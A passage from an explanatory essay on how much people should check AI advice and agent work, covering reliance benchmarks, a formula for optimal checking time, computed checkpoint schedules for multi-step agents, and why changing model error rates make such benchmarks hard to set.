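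A fair benchmark would have to cover every stage at which people can check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that reducing step-by-step supervision moves verification rather than removing it, because someone still has to set the agent's authority beforehand and validate the result afterwards. Code review can't replace every check on actions, since some actions leave no trace in the code. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers know little about whether careful code reviewers are just as careful when an agent asks permission to act.

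### When should a person follow the advice?

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compute a benchmark for following AI advice. They define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when it disagrees with the person's initial judgment. They divide the person's shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

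Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. In 70 of them, the details favour the AI, which is right 56 times. In the other 30, the details favour the person, who is right 24 times.

| Strategy | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 62 |
| Follow the AI on the 70 cases that favour it | 80 |
| Follow the AI on 75 cases, chosen as well as possible | 77 |
| Follow the AI on 75 cases, 15 of which favour the person | 65 |

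Good judgment can add 18 correct answers to the 62 that come from always following the AI. A person who uses the last strategy loses only 3 of those 18 by following the AI too often (a reliance loss of 17 percent). They lose another 12 by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it (a discrimination loss of 67 percent). Telling this person to trust the AI less would help little unless they also learned when to trust it.

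Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants over-relied on the AI, but this hurt their performance much less than accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

The framework doesn't set a standard for checking, because its rational user takes in all the available information without any time or effort. A large discrimination loss could come from people who never looked at the evidence or from people who looked and misjudged it.

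Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, come closer because they also recorded checking. They paid 1,501 people to judge whether 30 statements each were true, with a bonus of 35 cents per correct answer and a lottery that rewarded accuracy. An AI based on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the probability that each statement was true. They had calibrated these probabilities, so that, for example, about 80 percent of the statements rated 80 percent likely were true, and they told participants this. Participants clicked a link to a Google search for 36 percent of statements, reported using outside sources for 64 percent, and spent an average of 47 seconds per statement.

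On statements where the AI gave a probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, participants would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best possible way to combine people's answers with the AI's probabilities. The combination did no measurably better than the AI alone on these statements. Any checking people did there seems to have added almost nothing on average, which makes them skeptical in Moray and Inagaki's sense.

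Checking was more useful when the AI was unsure. At a probability of 50 percent, participants got 62 percent of statements right, while following the AI would have been no better than guessing. The improvement was worth about 4 cents a statement in bonuses, plus a better chance in the lottery. Whether that was worth the effort depends on how much participants valued their time, which the benchmark does not include.

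In a second stage of the experiment, seeing the AI's assessments reduced the share of statements that people checked with outside sources from 69 to 63 percent. Good advice reduces the value of further research, so this drop alone isn't evidence of complacency. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which someone must decide whether to treat a patient and can investigate first. Without AI, the decisions are worth 0.36 on average, but investigating subtracts 0.24, leaving 0.12. With an AI that identifies the severe cases, further investigation is no longer worthwhile, so the decisions are worth only 0.30 but nothing is subtracted. Measuring only the quality of decisions would make the AI look harmful, even though the person is better off with it.

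### How long, and when, to check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long someone should spend checking an AI's draft. Suppose that the draft contains an error with probability *p*, that finding an error takes *s* minutes on average, and that missing one costs *D* minutes more than repairing it. If the chance of not yet having found the error decays exponentially with the time *t* spent looking, the cost that depends on checking is

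*t* + *pD* × e^(−*t*/*s*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *t* to zero gives

best checking time = *s* × ln(*pD*/*s*),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With *s* = 5 and *D* = 590, a person should spend about 12 minutes on each draft from an AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time, but only 50 seconds if it is wrong 1 percent of the time. They would catch about 92 percent of the first AI's errors and 15 percent of the second's.

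The second figure is close to the 13.6 percent of dangerous commands that the Claude Code testers refused, so a catch rate that low can be consistent with optimal checking. But the tradeoff is very different for Claude Code, where a permission prompt takes seconds to read and a destructive command in a real project can do great damage, so most prompts there may well be worth checking. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so we don't know how closely people would follow it.

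In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compute when a person should check an agent during a multi-step task. Checking after every step wastes time, but an error found only at the end may force the agent to redo most of the work. Their method works backwards from the last step. For each possible next checkpoint, it adds up the time to confirm the work so far and the expected time to find an error, redo the affected steps and finish the task. It then picks the checkpoint with the lowest total.

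They tested the schedule on 48 people supervising simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the computed checkpoints and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5 percent. The saving was about 29 percent when the error came early, but when it came late the extra checks made the task 4.5 percent slower. Every task in this comparison contained an error, but based on the accuracy figures the researchers used, about a third of tasks would contain none, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

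The participants had to check at scheduled times, so the experiment doesn't show whether people left to themselves check too rarely. Zhou and colleagues did find a reason to suspect they might, since many participants thought shopping was trivial and expected to check it less, although agents often failed at it. A direct test could use the same simulated agents, let people choose their own checkpoints, and compare those with the computed ones.

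### Why the benchmark is harder to set

In AutoCAMS, the experimenters chose the aid's failure rate and used the same aid throughout. But an AI model's error rate varies from task to task, and companies keep replacing the models. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI was negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The amount of checking that suited the 2024 model would be far too high for the 2026 one.

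Users may not be able to learn the new rate in time. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. To be 95 percent confident that an AI meets that standard, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At ten drafts a day, that would take seven working weeks, by which time the company may have released another model.

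It is also much harder to list what people should check. The AutoCAMS experimenters had a short list of malfunctions and knew which readings would distinguish them. Code can fail in far more ways, and passing tests rules out only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as an error. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent sometimes booked a hotel that was slightly more expensive than necessary but had better transport links. A researcher would have to decide whether that booking was wrong before scoring how completely someone checked it.

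The best amount of checking differs between users. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), it depends on how reliably a worker can detect errors and how efficiently they could do the task themselves. Lijo's formula can be applied to an example in which an AI's drafts are wrong 3 percent of the time and a missed error wastes 590 more minutes than a repaired one. An expert who needs five minutes on average to find an error should check each draft for about six minutes. A novice who needs 20 minutes should not check at all, because checking would take more time than it would save on average. The novice would look complacent in a log of their checking, although both are doing what the benchmark requires.
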